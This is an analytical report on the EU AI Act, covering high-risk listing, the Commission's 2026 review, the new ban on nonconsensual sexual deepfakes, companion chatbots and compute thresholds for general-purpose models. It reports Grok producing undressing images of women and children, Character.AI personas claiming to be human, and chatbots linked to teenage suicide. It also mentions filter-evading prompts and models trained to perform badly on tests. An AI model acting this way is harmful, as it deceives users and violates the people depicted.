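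| Sorts applications | Exempt | Yes, with a shorter entry | Documented assessment |
| Teaches independent learners | Unlisted | No | Transparency, if users chat with the AI |

The third product could become high-risk without any change to its code if a school began using it to decide which level of class each pupil should join, which is a listed use. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in this way takes on the provider's duties. The original company must then help the new provider comply, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

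Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider can't avoid high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its marketing or examples promote those uses. This matters most for general-purpose AI systems.

### What applies to everything else

The Act's bans and the transparency rules in Article 50 still apply to unlisted systems. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. They must also mark AI-generated images, audio, video and text in a way that software can detect. Anyone who uses AI to recognise emotions must inform the people exposed to it, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must generally disclose that it is artificial.

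Companies that provide or use AI at work must also support their staff's understanding of it. The European Parliament and Council weakened this duty in 2026, so companies no longer have to ensure any particular level of knowledge. Article 95 encourages providers to follow codes of conduct and apply the high-risk requirements voluntarily.

The EU's general product safety law also requires consumer products to be safe, and the AI Act's preamble describes it as a safety net for AI products that aren't high-risk. But that law is designed to prevent injury and illness, so it offers little to someone whose rental application an algorithm unfairly rejects. That person would have to rely on data protection or discrimination law.

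Articles 79 to 82 give national authorities powers over systems already on the market:

- Under Article 79, an authority that has good reason to think an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must check whether it complies with the Act. If it doesn't, the authority can make the provider correct, withdraw or recall it.
- Article 80 covers providers that wrongly claim the Article 6(3) exemption. An authority can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the requirements.
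- Under Article 81, the Commission settles disagreements between member states about such measures.
- Article 82 lets an authority act against a system that complies with the Act but is dangerous anyway. It applies only to high-risk systems.

The limit in Article 82 leaves a gap, because the Act requires so little of unlisted systems that a harmful one may comply fully. Authorities could probably use general market surveillance law if the system threatened users' health or safety, but they would find it much harder to stop unfair treatment that way.

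### How the Commission can change the list

The Commission can add a use to Annex III through a delegated act, without a new law. *Article 7* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the use to belong to one of the annex's eight existing areas and to pose at least as much risk as the systems already listed.

To compare risks, the Commission considers how widely people use the system, how much autonomy it has, how severe the harm could be and whether anyone can reverse it. It also considers whether the people affected can opt out, how vulnerable they are, what benefits the system offers and whether other EU laws already deal with the risk. But the Act doesn't say how to weigh these factors or which listed use to compare the system with. Gasiola and colleagues found no official method for calculating risk in any of the Commission's documents, from its original impact assessment to its recent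 guidelines.

Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. To remove a use, the Commission must show that it no longer poses any significant risk and that deleting it would not lower the overall level of protection.

The Commission can't create a ninth area, however dangerous the use. Adding one requires ordinary legislation, and the Commission doesn't have to review the areas until 2 August 2028. The Act could have let the Commission add areas too, but officials could then have extended costly duties to whole sectors that elected legislators had never discussed.

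The delay to the high-risk rules may also have delayed the power to expand them. The artificialintelligenceact.eu page gives 2 December 2027 as the date Article 7 starts to apply to Annex III. If that is right, no new listing could take effect before about March 2028, or June if Parliament or the governments extended the objection period. This is not entirely clear, because another article gives the Commission its delegated powers for five years from August 2024.

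### The Commission's first review

Article 112 requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change Annex III or the list of bans. The Commission published its first findings on 20 May 2026 in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*. The Commission consulted member states, asked the public for views and searched records of AI incidents.

Many member states saw no need to change Annex III, and seven confirmed this in writing. The public consultation, in June and July 2025, drew 547 responses. Of these, 150 came from companies, 93 from associations, 56 from civil society organisations and only five from consumer organisations. Around 20% of respondents proposed adding uses or areas, or broadening existing uses. The Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the list, so the other 80% of responses are weak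 evidence of support for it.

For incidents, the Commission used a database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The database uses AI to collect reports of harm, mainly from the news. It contained 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to the end of May 2025, which the Commission sorted in stages:

1. Almost half were outside the Act's scope or sufficiently covered by other EU laws, such as those on privacy and copyright.
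2. About 10% involved regulated products, mainly medical devices and self-driving vehicles. Others concerned transparency or harm that had not yet happened.
3. About 30%, or roughly 1,100, were relevant enough to study closely.
4. Two thirds of those related to the Act's bans. The other third, or roughly 380, probably belonged to one of Annex III's eight areas.

A substantial portion of that last group seemed to match a listed use, such as scanning CVs or flagging people on housing benefits for fraud. But a "considerable number" were in a listed area without clearly matching any use in it. Many of these were political disinformation campaigns, mostly involving deepfakes. The Commission also judged some unlisted uses, including cameras that detect traffic offences, to be less risky than the listed ones.

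The Commission gave no exact figures for these groups because the database entries were often too short to classify reliably. It also acknowledged that the database was incomplete, contained unverified reports and covered the whole world. News coverage adds another bias, because journalists are likely to report a fake video of a politician but much less likely to report that software rejected someone's application for a flat. The applicant may not know that the landlord used AI. The incident count is therefore useful for finding conspicuous problems, but it can't show that a less visible use is safe.

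### Gaps in insurance, housing and debt collection

Annex III covers AI that assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance, but respondents to the consultation pointed out that it doesn't mention motor, home, professional liability or disability insurance. An insurer's AI could therefore be high-risk when it prices health insurance but unlisted when it prices disability insurance, even if it uses similar medical information.

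Tenant screening is a similar case. If a company scored a person on their income and payment history, selling the score to a bank deciding on a personal loan would be a listed use, but selling it to a landlord choosing a tenant would not clearly be one. Respondents raised the same problem with AI that decides who can get a phone contract or a utility supply.

Another suggestion was debt collection, where energy, telecoms and financial companies increasingly use AI. The Commission thought this might fit under essential services or justice, in which case it could add the use to the high-risk list without new legislation. Other suggestions included AI that informs decisions about evacuations and lockdowns, and AI that keeps critical infrastructure running but isn't a safety component.

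One member state proposed listing AI that helps authorities decide on driving licences, firearms licences and permits to handle explosives. The Commission found "scant evidence" that this use was risky enough to list. Two months later, the European Parliament and Council used tools for assessing permits and licences as an example of how bias can keep some groups from public services. They allowed providers of unlisted systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, but didn't require them to look for bias.

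### Why the Commission chose to wait

The European Commission proposed no additions to Annex III. It said it would monitor the gaps and collect data on actual harm. Its main reason was that the high-risk rules had not started to apply, so nobody had practical experience of where they fell short. It also expected its guidelines to clarify some borderline cases, and noted that other EU laws might already deal with some of the risks.

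This argument is reasonable for uses that the list might already cover. For example, some respondents wanted a clearer reference to social housing, and guidelines could settle whether the existing entry on public benefits covers it. But guidelines cannot extend the entry on life and health insurance to motor insurance. The review also repeatedly referred questions to "forthcoming" guidelines, although the Commission had published the draft a day earlier. The review's incident data were almost a year old by then.

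A larger problem is that the Commission wants evidence of harm before it lists a use, but much of that evidence would become available only after listing. Providers of high-risk systems must keep records and report serious incidents, but providers of unlisted systems generally don't have to. The EPA had the same difficulty with old chemicals under the original TSCA.

Article 7 lets the Commission consider "significant concerns" about likely harm, supported by reports or documented allegations, without waiting for proof of harm. Tenant screening also raises concerns under several of the Act's other criteria, since applicants usually have less power than landlords and can't easily opt out. This doesn't prove that tenant screening is as risky as credit scoring, but the Commission could order a study of the question before the high-risk rules start. Its next review is due in 2026, and it has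 promised to gather data for that review more systematically.

### Legal certainty and the risk of under-classification

The best argument for a closed list is that a company can check whether its system is covered before it invests. If the Act covered any AI with a significant effect on people's lives, thousands of small firms would have to guess what a regulator might later consider significant. Kaplow's work on rules and standards suggests that a precise rule is cheaper to follow than a standard when many people have to apply it. A closed list also spares harmless products in sensitive areas, such as a tool that helps a school plan its timetable.

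In practice, the list gives less certainty than this suggests. The draft guidelines take more than 140 pages to explain Annex III, and providers must still judge whether a task is preparatory or influences a decision. The lenient default is also harder to defend for uses that closely resemble listed ones. Legislators considered credit scoring dangerous enough to list, so tenant screening, which resembles it, is more likely to be harmful than a randomly chosen AI system, just as BPS was more suspect than most chemicals because it resembled BPA.

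Gasiola and colleagues worry that providers will classify their own systems as less risky than they are, which they call "risk hacking". A provider could calculate the chance that one interaction causes harm, which may be tiny, and ignore the chance that at least one of millions of interactions does so over a year. It could also collect very little data, observe no harm and conclude that the probability is zero. They suggest asking for estimates under several definitions of probability, so that a provider can't just choose the one that gives the lowest risk.

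The draft guidelines would make some misuse of the exemption harder. Under the Commission's reading, providers claiming the exemption must show that the system's task meets one of the four conditions, which authorities should interpret narrowly. Providers don't make a separate estimate of risk. If a provider split a high-risk product into several harmless-looking parts, authorities would assess the parts together if their combined output influences a decision. The provider would have to misdescribe the task itself, and an authority could check that description by examining the product.

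But the registration rules give providers a reason to decide that a borderline product has no listed use at all. They then avoid documenting their reasoning and registering in the database, as they would have to if they claimed the exemption. This is less work and less likely to attract attention. An authority can still investigate, but only once it knows the product exists. It is too early to measure how often providers will classify their systems too low, because the high-risk duties haven't started.

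### Start dates and systems already on sale

Annex III duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. IAPP reports that more than 110 EU-based businesses were among those lobbying for a two-year pause, and Regulation 2026/1744 delayed the duties by sixteen months. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which providers can follow to show that they comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, explains that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

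| Date | What starts or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans, and marking of AI-generated content by older systems |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for regulated products, and the review of Annex III's areas |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance by older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

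Until December 2027, providers of listed systems have few duties under the Act that providers of unlisted systems don't. The review of the listed areas is due eight months later, which leaves little time to learn how the rules work in practice.

The exemption for medical AI already on the market also covers Annex III systems, with an earlier cutoff. A company that launches a recruitment tool before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same design without the high-risk duties, but a rival that launches a similar one in January 2028 must comply from the start. This gives companies a reason to launch early and avoid major improvements, although most software changes often enough that some systems will lose the exemption fairly soon. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

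The cutoff is a fixed date, so it doesn't change when the Commission lists a new use. Suppose the Commission added tenant screening in 2030. As the rule is worded, a tool launched in 2026 would apparently stay exempt until its design changed significantly, while one launched in 2029 would have to comply unless the delegated act gave it extra time.

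## Two novel uses, sexual deepfakes and companion chatbots

The European Commission proposed no additions to Annex III in its review, but it found a possible gap in the AI Act's list of bans. The gap concerned AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. Legislators had not named such systems in 2024, but EU law has prohibited them since 2 December 2026. The same review considered AI companions and mental health chatbots, which legislators had also not named. Most of these are still subject to few requirements under the Act.

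### From the first nudifying app to the ban

Sexual deepfakes were a known problem years before legislators finished the AI Act. In June 2019 an app called DeepNude turned photos of clothed women into fake nudes. Its maker withdrew it within days, but copies spread. Later that year Deeptrace, a Dutch security company, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as non-consensual pornography. In September 2023, while negotiators were still working on the Act, girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo discovered that boys had used a similar app on their photos.

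The 2024 Act dealt with deepfakes mainly by requiring labels. A label can stop a fake speech from misleading voters, but a fake nude humiliates the person in it even if everyone knows it is fake.

| Date | Event | Months until the ban applied |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | DeepNude appears | 89 |
| September 2023 | Almendralejo case | 38 |
| January 2024 | Fake explicit images of Taylor Swift spread on X | 34 |
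| August 2024 | AI Act enters into force | 28 |
| May 2025 | Most member states consulted see no need to change the bans | 18 |
| November 2025 | Commission proposes amendments to the Act, without a ban | 12 |
| December 2025 | Grok scandal begins | 11 |
| May 2026 | Commission publishes its review | 6 |
| July 2026 | Parliament and Council adopt the ban | 4 |

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photos, and it often did so in public replies. The Commission had proposed its amendments to the AI Act only weeks earlier, so supporters of a ban already had a bill to attach it to. Eurochild's *Joint Letter EP Digital Omnibus on AI February 2026* (2026) criticized the proposal for failing to protect children from nudifying AI. Among the governments, Spain pushed for a prohibition. Slovenia supported Spain in comments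 collected by the Council of the EU but warned against duplicating existing law. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits Michael McNamara, who led Parliament's work on the amendments, with spearheading the ban.

The Commission published its review only seven weeks before Parliament and the Council adopted the ban, so the review probably had little influence. Evidence had been building up for years, but legislators acted within about six months of a scandal that broke while a suitable bill was open. The Commission can add a use to Annex III by delegated act, whereas a new ban needs ordinary legislation, which is supposed to be slower but in this case produced a result first.

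### Why the existing bans did not fit

Article 5(1)(a) of the Act bans AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans require significant harm. The Commission concluded that neither covered sexual deepfakes, because the systems don't manipulate children or other victims into harmful behaviour. Someone who uses a nudifying app knows what it does, and the person pictured may never have heard of the app. By contrast, a fraudster's deepfake of a family member deceives the victim into handing over money, so the manipulation ban might apply if the loss is large enough.

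Slovenia's concern about duplication was partly justified, because a 2024 directive on violence against women already requires member states to make sharing sexual deepfakes a crime by June 2027. But these laws punish the person who shares an image, usually after the victim has suffered, and do much less to stop companies from selling the apps that make the images.

### What the ban covers

The new Article 5(1)(ba) applies to any AI system that "generates or manipulates realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing "an identifiable natural person’s intimate parts" or such a person "engaged in sexually explicit activities". The system is lawful if the person shown gives consent that is "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". A separate point, (bb), covers child sexual abuse material, with an exception for people who have a legal right to make it, such as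 police investigating a crime or testers checking whether a system complies.

The recitals, which explain the amendment, narrow the ban on intimate images. A picture counts as realistic if it shows the person's face, voice or body in a credible way, even if the setting is absurd. Cartoons don't count, nor do nudes of unidentifiable people. Changing the background of an existing intimate photo is also allowed, because it doesn't expose more of the body.

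The ban also doesn't cover realistic pictures of partly dressed people if they show no intimate parts or explicit acts. This is a significant limit, since many of the Grok images put women in bikinis or underwear. Legislators set it because a broader ban could have caught swimwear advertising and apps for trying on clothes. But a woman whose colleague makes such a picture of her without asking may not accept the distinction.

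*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Unlike the high-risk duties, the ban does not exempt existing systems, so even old nudifying apps had to leave the market on 2 December 2026.

### General image models with safeguards

Almost any capable image model could produce a fake nude if nothing prevented it, so a ban on the capability would have removed most image generators from the market. The European Union therefore limited the ban on selling these systems to two situations:

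- The system's intended purpose is to make the prohibited material.
- The material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, users can obtain it without significant technical modification, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it and to correct misuse.

Suppose a general image generator blocks requests to undress people, but a user finds an odd wording that gets past the filter. The provider can stay within the law if its safeguards were adequate for that kind of system and it corrects the problem once it learns of it. If the generator has no filter and produces fake nudes on request, the provider breaks the law, even if it advertises the product only for designing birthday cards. Most of the Act's high-risk classes depend on the provider's stated purpose, but this ban also depends on what users can foreseeably do with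 the product.

The recitals mention cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Under them, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The standard will therefore become stricter as safeguards improve, without legislators having to rewrite the Act. The drawback, which Kaplow identified in general standards, is that each provider has to work out what the words require.

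Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, will probably cause the most difficulty. A user who retrains one to produce nudes may have made a significant technical modification, in which case the original provider would not be responsible. The provider's argument is much weaker if a user can just switch off a filter. According to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), the Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

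People who use AI systems break the ban only if they set out to make the prohibited material. An artist who gets an explicit image by accident does not break it, even if the provider should have had better safeguards.

### Why most companion chatbots are unlisted

Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, describe AI companions as chatbots designed for personalised, emotionally engaging conversation. Character.AI and Replika are well-known examples. Some people also use general chatbots such as ChatGPT this way.

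Most entries in Annex III concern AI that helps someone make a decision about a person, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. A companion chatbot makes no such decisions, and any harm comes from its conversations with the user. The Commission therefore found that most self-help chatbots match no listed use, but it described some exceptions.

| What the chatbot does | Likely treatment in EU law |
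|---|---|
| Chats by text as a friend | Must disclose that it is AI |
| Offers treatment for depression | Medical device, and probably high-risk AI |
| Judges the user's mood from their voice | High-risk AI, as emotion recognition |
| Manipulates a vulnerable user into serious self-harm | Possibly banned |

Medical device law applies if the maker markets the chatbot for a specific mental health condition or for guiding users through therapy. The maker can usually avoid this by calling the product a wellbeing tool, much as American firms use the FDA's wellness exclusion. The Act's emotion-recognition entry covers only systems that use biometric data, such as a voice or a face. It does not cover a chatbot that infers despair from a user's typed words, although the words may be better evidence of despair than the voice.

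One member state asked whether therapy chatbots should be high-risk, and respondents to the Commission's consultation also repeatedly raised companion chatbots. The Commission chose to monitor both. It argued that the existing bans might cover the worst products, and that data protection law and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, might help with others. It also argued that telling users they are talking to AI could reduce some of the psychological risk.

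That disclosure duty has applied since August 2026, but it may not work well in role-play. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips reports asking several chatbots in November whether they were human. One Character.AI persona replied that she was, and another, playing Oscar Wilde, claimed to be "quite human". These are only a few conversations, and the screen may have shown a notice elsewhere that the chatbot was an AI. But a lonely user who has read such a notice could still become attached, so disclosure addresses only part of the risk.

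### Evidence of harm and benefit

The most serious allegations concern suicide. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its personas. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, reports settlements in five wrongful-death cases against companion platforms, and a €5 million privacy fine that Italy imposed on Replika. The individual cases show that such harm is plausible and can be irreversible, but they can't show how common it is, and a settlement isn't a finding that the chatbot caused the death.

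Surveys cover more people but are weaker evidence of cause. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 970 French children and teenagers aged 11 to 17. Of the regular companion users, 50% reported negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of the whole sample. This difference could arise because companions make teenagers unhappy or because unhappy teenagers seek them out. Among companion users, 59% felt they spent more time on these products than they wanted to, compared with 45% for general-purpose AI.

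Trials have had mixed results. In a 2025 study by MIT and OpenAI, 981 adults used ChatGPT for four weeks. The heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, but participants chose how much to chat, so loneliness could again be the cause of heavy use. In the same year, researchers at Dartmouth tested a chatbot called Therabot. Users with depression reported an average 51% drop in symptoms, a much larger improvement than people on a waiting list reported. However, the researchers had designed Therabot for therapy and monitored its messages, so the result can't be extended to a companion designed for entertainment.

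### The EU's proposal for children

On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, a separate law on children's use of online services. In October 2025 a European Parliament committee had backed a minimum age of 16 for using companion chatbots without parental consent, according to MLex's *EU Parliament wants EU-wide age limit of 16 for social media* (2025). MLex's *Under-13s shouldn’t be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (2026) summarises a report written for the Commission before the proposal, which recommended requiring providers to prove that their services are safe for minors.

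*Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) explains the main duties in Article 14 of the proposal. Providers would have to avoid designs that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would have to assess risks before release and, unless they are very small firms, monitor them afterwards. Social networks and games could not switch a companion on automatically for minors. The duties would apply both to dedicated companions and to general chatbots that minors can use, so a firm could not avoid them by calling its companion an assistant.

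The proposal would generally ban children under 13 from having social media accounts but let them use chatbots under parental controls, a difference Galissaire questions. In the French survey, 16% of 11- and 12-year-olds already used companion chatbots regularly, and only 32% of all parents surveyed felt they had enough support to guide their children's use of AI.

The rule on memory shows how hard it is to write duties for companion chatbots. By default, a chatbot could not use what a minor had told it in earlier conversations. This should make the relationship feel less continuous, but the chatbot may also miss that a child talked about suicide the night before. The proposal therefore makes an exception for safety, but to use it, the provider would presumably have to keep records of all those earlier conversations.

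Parliament and the governments still have to agree on the KIDS Act. It wouldn't add companions to Annex III, so companions for adults would remain unlisted. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the AI Act's Advisory Forum discussed companions as a possible subject for its work on 16 November, but that discussion doesn't create a legal duty.

### The narrower American response

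New York and California have regulated companion chatbots without first deciding whether the whole category is dangerous. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to detect signs of suicidal thinking, refer users to crisis services and remind them regularly that they aren't talking to a human. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of violation.

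California's SB 243, which covers companion chatbots, has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires operators to have a plan for handling suicidal users, take steps to keep sexually explicit material away from minors, and remind minors every three hours to take a break. Injured users can sue, so enforcement doesn't depend on an official noticing the problem. The law defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet a user's social needs, and excludes products such as customer service bots and simple voice assistants.

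That definition may still be hard to apply. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), prepared for Virginia's legislature, argues that separating companions from other chatbots isn't meaningful for policy, because the risks come from language models and design features that both share. This is a good argument against relying on a product's label, but it applies less to a definition based on what the chatbot can do, like California's.

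The FDA has moved more slowly. On 6 November 2025, its Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health, none of which the FDA had authorised by then. Members considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression, then riskier versions, such as one for children. They discussed clinical evidence, monitoring after sale and how to involve a person during a crisis. The committee can only advise, and the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper isn't guidance. For now, a new type of chatbot sold as treatment would normally start in class III.

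In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns of a patchwork of state rules that is costly to follow. He favours targeted safeguards over bans that would cut children off from useful tools. One US Senate bill would require family accounts for children who use chatbots and parental consent for teenagers.

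### Why one use was easier to list

Public attention alone doesn't explain the difference, since the deaths linked to companion chatbots also received wide coverage. The timing of the Grok scandal made legislation easier, but companions were under discussion during the same months, and legislators could have addressed them in the same bill.

It mattered more that sexual deepfakes are easier to identify than emotional dependency. An official can usually tell by looking at a picture whether it shows a real person naked, and a provider can test its model in an afternoon by trying to make such pictures. Emotional dependency develops over weeks of conversations that may each seem harmless, and the same chatbot behaviour can comfort one teenager and isolate another. A sexual deepfake also violates the person in it as soon as someone makes it, so nobody had to run an experiment to establish the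 harm. For companion chatbots, researchers still have to separate the effects of the chatbot from those of the loneliness that led people to use it.

The benefits to users differ even more. In the earlier calculation, C, the loss from controlling a safe product, is close to zero for apps built to undress people without consent, because they have hardly any legitimate users. Legislators protected general image models, which are valuable, by permitting those with adequate safeguards. For companion chatbots, C could be large if many users find comfort in them, and p, the share of dangerous products, is unknown.

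This is a good reason not to ban companions, but a weaker reason to leave them unlisted. The AI Act offers few options between disclosure and the full set of high-risk duties, so the Commission would have to justify the whole set before it could add even a simple duty to refer suicidal users to a crisis line. New York and California instead chose a few specific duties. A referral duty needs much less evidence to justify, because it places little burden on companies and is useful whether or not the chatbot caused the user's distress.

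## General-purpose AI models and the tier added for them

Most companion chatbots run on models that can also write code, translate contracts and answer medical questions. A list of uses is hard to apply to such a model because its maker doesn't sell it for any one use. EU legislators eventually created a separate tier for general-purpose AI models and sorted the models in it by capability instead of use.

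The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no tier for general-purpose AI models. According to the European Parliament, the proposal distinguished between unacceptable, high and limited risks. A system's class depended largely on its intended purpose, and a general-purpose language model had none. The model would have stayed outside the listed categories until a firm built it into a product with a listed use. That firm would then have had to meet the duties for high-risk systems, although it hadn't trained the model and might know little about how it worked.

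### From exclusion to a separate tier

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No rules |
| November 2021 | Slovenia's draft for the Council | Outside the Act until someone gives it an intended purpose |
| December 2022 | Council's position | High-risk requirements, which the Commission would first adapt, unless the maker rules out all high-risk uses |
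| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Separate duties for every "foundation model" |
| December 2023 | Political agreement | Basic duties for all models, heavier ones for those with systemic risk |

The dates only partly support the common view that ChatGPT caused this change. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council adopted its position, but governments had been drafting rules for general-purpose AI since the spring. ChatGPT had more influence in Parliament, whose members were still working on their text when it became a mass product. They wrote duties for the model itself, which no longer depended on whether it might end up in a high-risk product. Its maker would have had to reduce foreseeable risks, check the training data and register the model. Makers of text and image generators would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they trained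 on.

Opponents of such duties argued that harm comes from how a model is used, which its maker can't foresee. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, which Time magazine later published, OpenAI said that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, though customers could use it in high-risk ways. France, Germany and Italy made a similar argument in November 2023, weeks before the final deal. They wanted the Act to regulate applications and leave models to codes of conduct, partly because they feared that regulating models would hurt two European start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

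Supporters of inclusion replied that the firms building on a model usually can't inspect its training data or repair its faults, so a single fault can reappear in thousands of products. In April 2023 more than fifty researchers and organisations signed a statement, published by the AI Now Institute, warning that makers could escape the Council's version with a standard disclaimer. They had a good point, since makers of medical apps already choose their class through what they claim on the label.

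Some dangers don't depend on a listed use. None of the 25 entries in Annex III describes breaking into a computer network, but a model that can do this is dangerous whatever its maker sells it for. This was the best argument for a tier based on capability. Opponents of the tier still won a concession, because the heavy duties in the final Act apply only to the most capable models.

### Which models count

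Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. Nobody can count tasks precisely, so the Commission's July 2025 guidelines added an indicative threshold. They treat a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI, a research group, had identified at least 201 models at that level and another 126 that might reach it.

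The compute threshold alone does not decide whether a model is general-purpose. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives the example of a model that can only transcribe speech, which is not general-purpose however much computation went into it. A versatile model below the threshold can still qualify. A smaller variant of a large model can also qualify if the large model did, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

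Every provider in the tier must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content (copy of the guidelines on PPC Land, 2025). Most must also keep technical documentation and give information to the firms that build on their models, though the Act largely exempts open-source models from these two duties. Providers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

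The heavier duties apply to providers of models with systemic risk. According to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), these providers must evaluate their models, test them against deliberate attack, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents to the Commission and protect the models against theft and misuse.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act sets out two ways for a general-purpose AI model to be classified as having systemic risk. A model qualifies automatically if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can try to rebut the presumption with evidence about what the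 model can do.

### Estimating training compute

Outsiders can estimate the training compute of a language model with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Processing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter.

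DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the systemic-risk threshold. Wrongly using all 671 billion parameters in the calculation would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold.

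| Model | Year | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 0.03 times |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 0.33 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 times |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 0.30 times |

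The table has no leading model from 2026, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't publish the figures needed for the formula. Regulators have to rely on what these companies tell them. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, complains that the Act's most demanding duties depend on these self-declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute.

### Why compute is an imperfect measure

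Training compute measures what goes into a model, and developers keep getting more capability from the same amount. DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well on many tests as models trained with several times more computation. Two techniques make compute an even less reliable measure of capability.

Distillation trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Suppose a teacher model that uses 400 billion parameters per token generates a trillion tokens of worked answers, and a student model with 10 billion parameters is trained on them. Generating the answers takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token, and training the student takes 6 × 10^22. The Act's preamble counts synthetic data generation as part of training, so a careful provider would add the two. The total is still less than a tenth of the threshold, although the student has gained some of the abilities of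 a teacher whose own training compute may be far above it.

A developer can also let a finished model use more compute on each question. With DeepSeek-V3, a short answer of 500 tokens takes about 3.7 × 10^13 FLOP. If the model first generates 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses a hundred times as much compute and will often do better on hard mathematics or programming. This extra compute doesn't count towards the threshold, because the Act counts only compute used before deployment.

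Regulators use training compute, like the tonnage levels in REACH, because it is easy to measure, though it is an imperfect guide to danger. A company has to reserve its computers months in advance, so it knows roughly how large a training run will be before it starts. Tests of the model's abilities come later, and a developer can train a model to do well or badly on a particular test. Compute is also expensive, so a threshold exempts universities and small firms without anyone examining their models. Heim and Koessler, two governance researchers, argued in 2024 that regulators should use compute as a first filter and then look at a model's capabilities before deciding what its developer must do.

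The 10^25 FLOP threshold is becoming less selective. DeepSeek put the cost of DeepSeek-V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. At the same price per operation, a run that reached the threshold would cost about $17 million, which many companies can afford. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months.

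The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The leading AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. According to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But by April, the Commission still hadn't committed to changing it.

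A higher threshold would exclude more models that pose little danger, but it would also exclude more of the capable ones, which the Act relies on designation to cover.

### Designation as a catch-all

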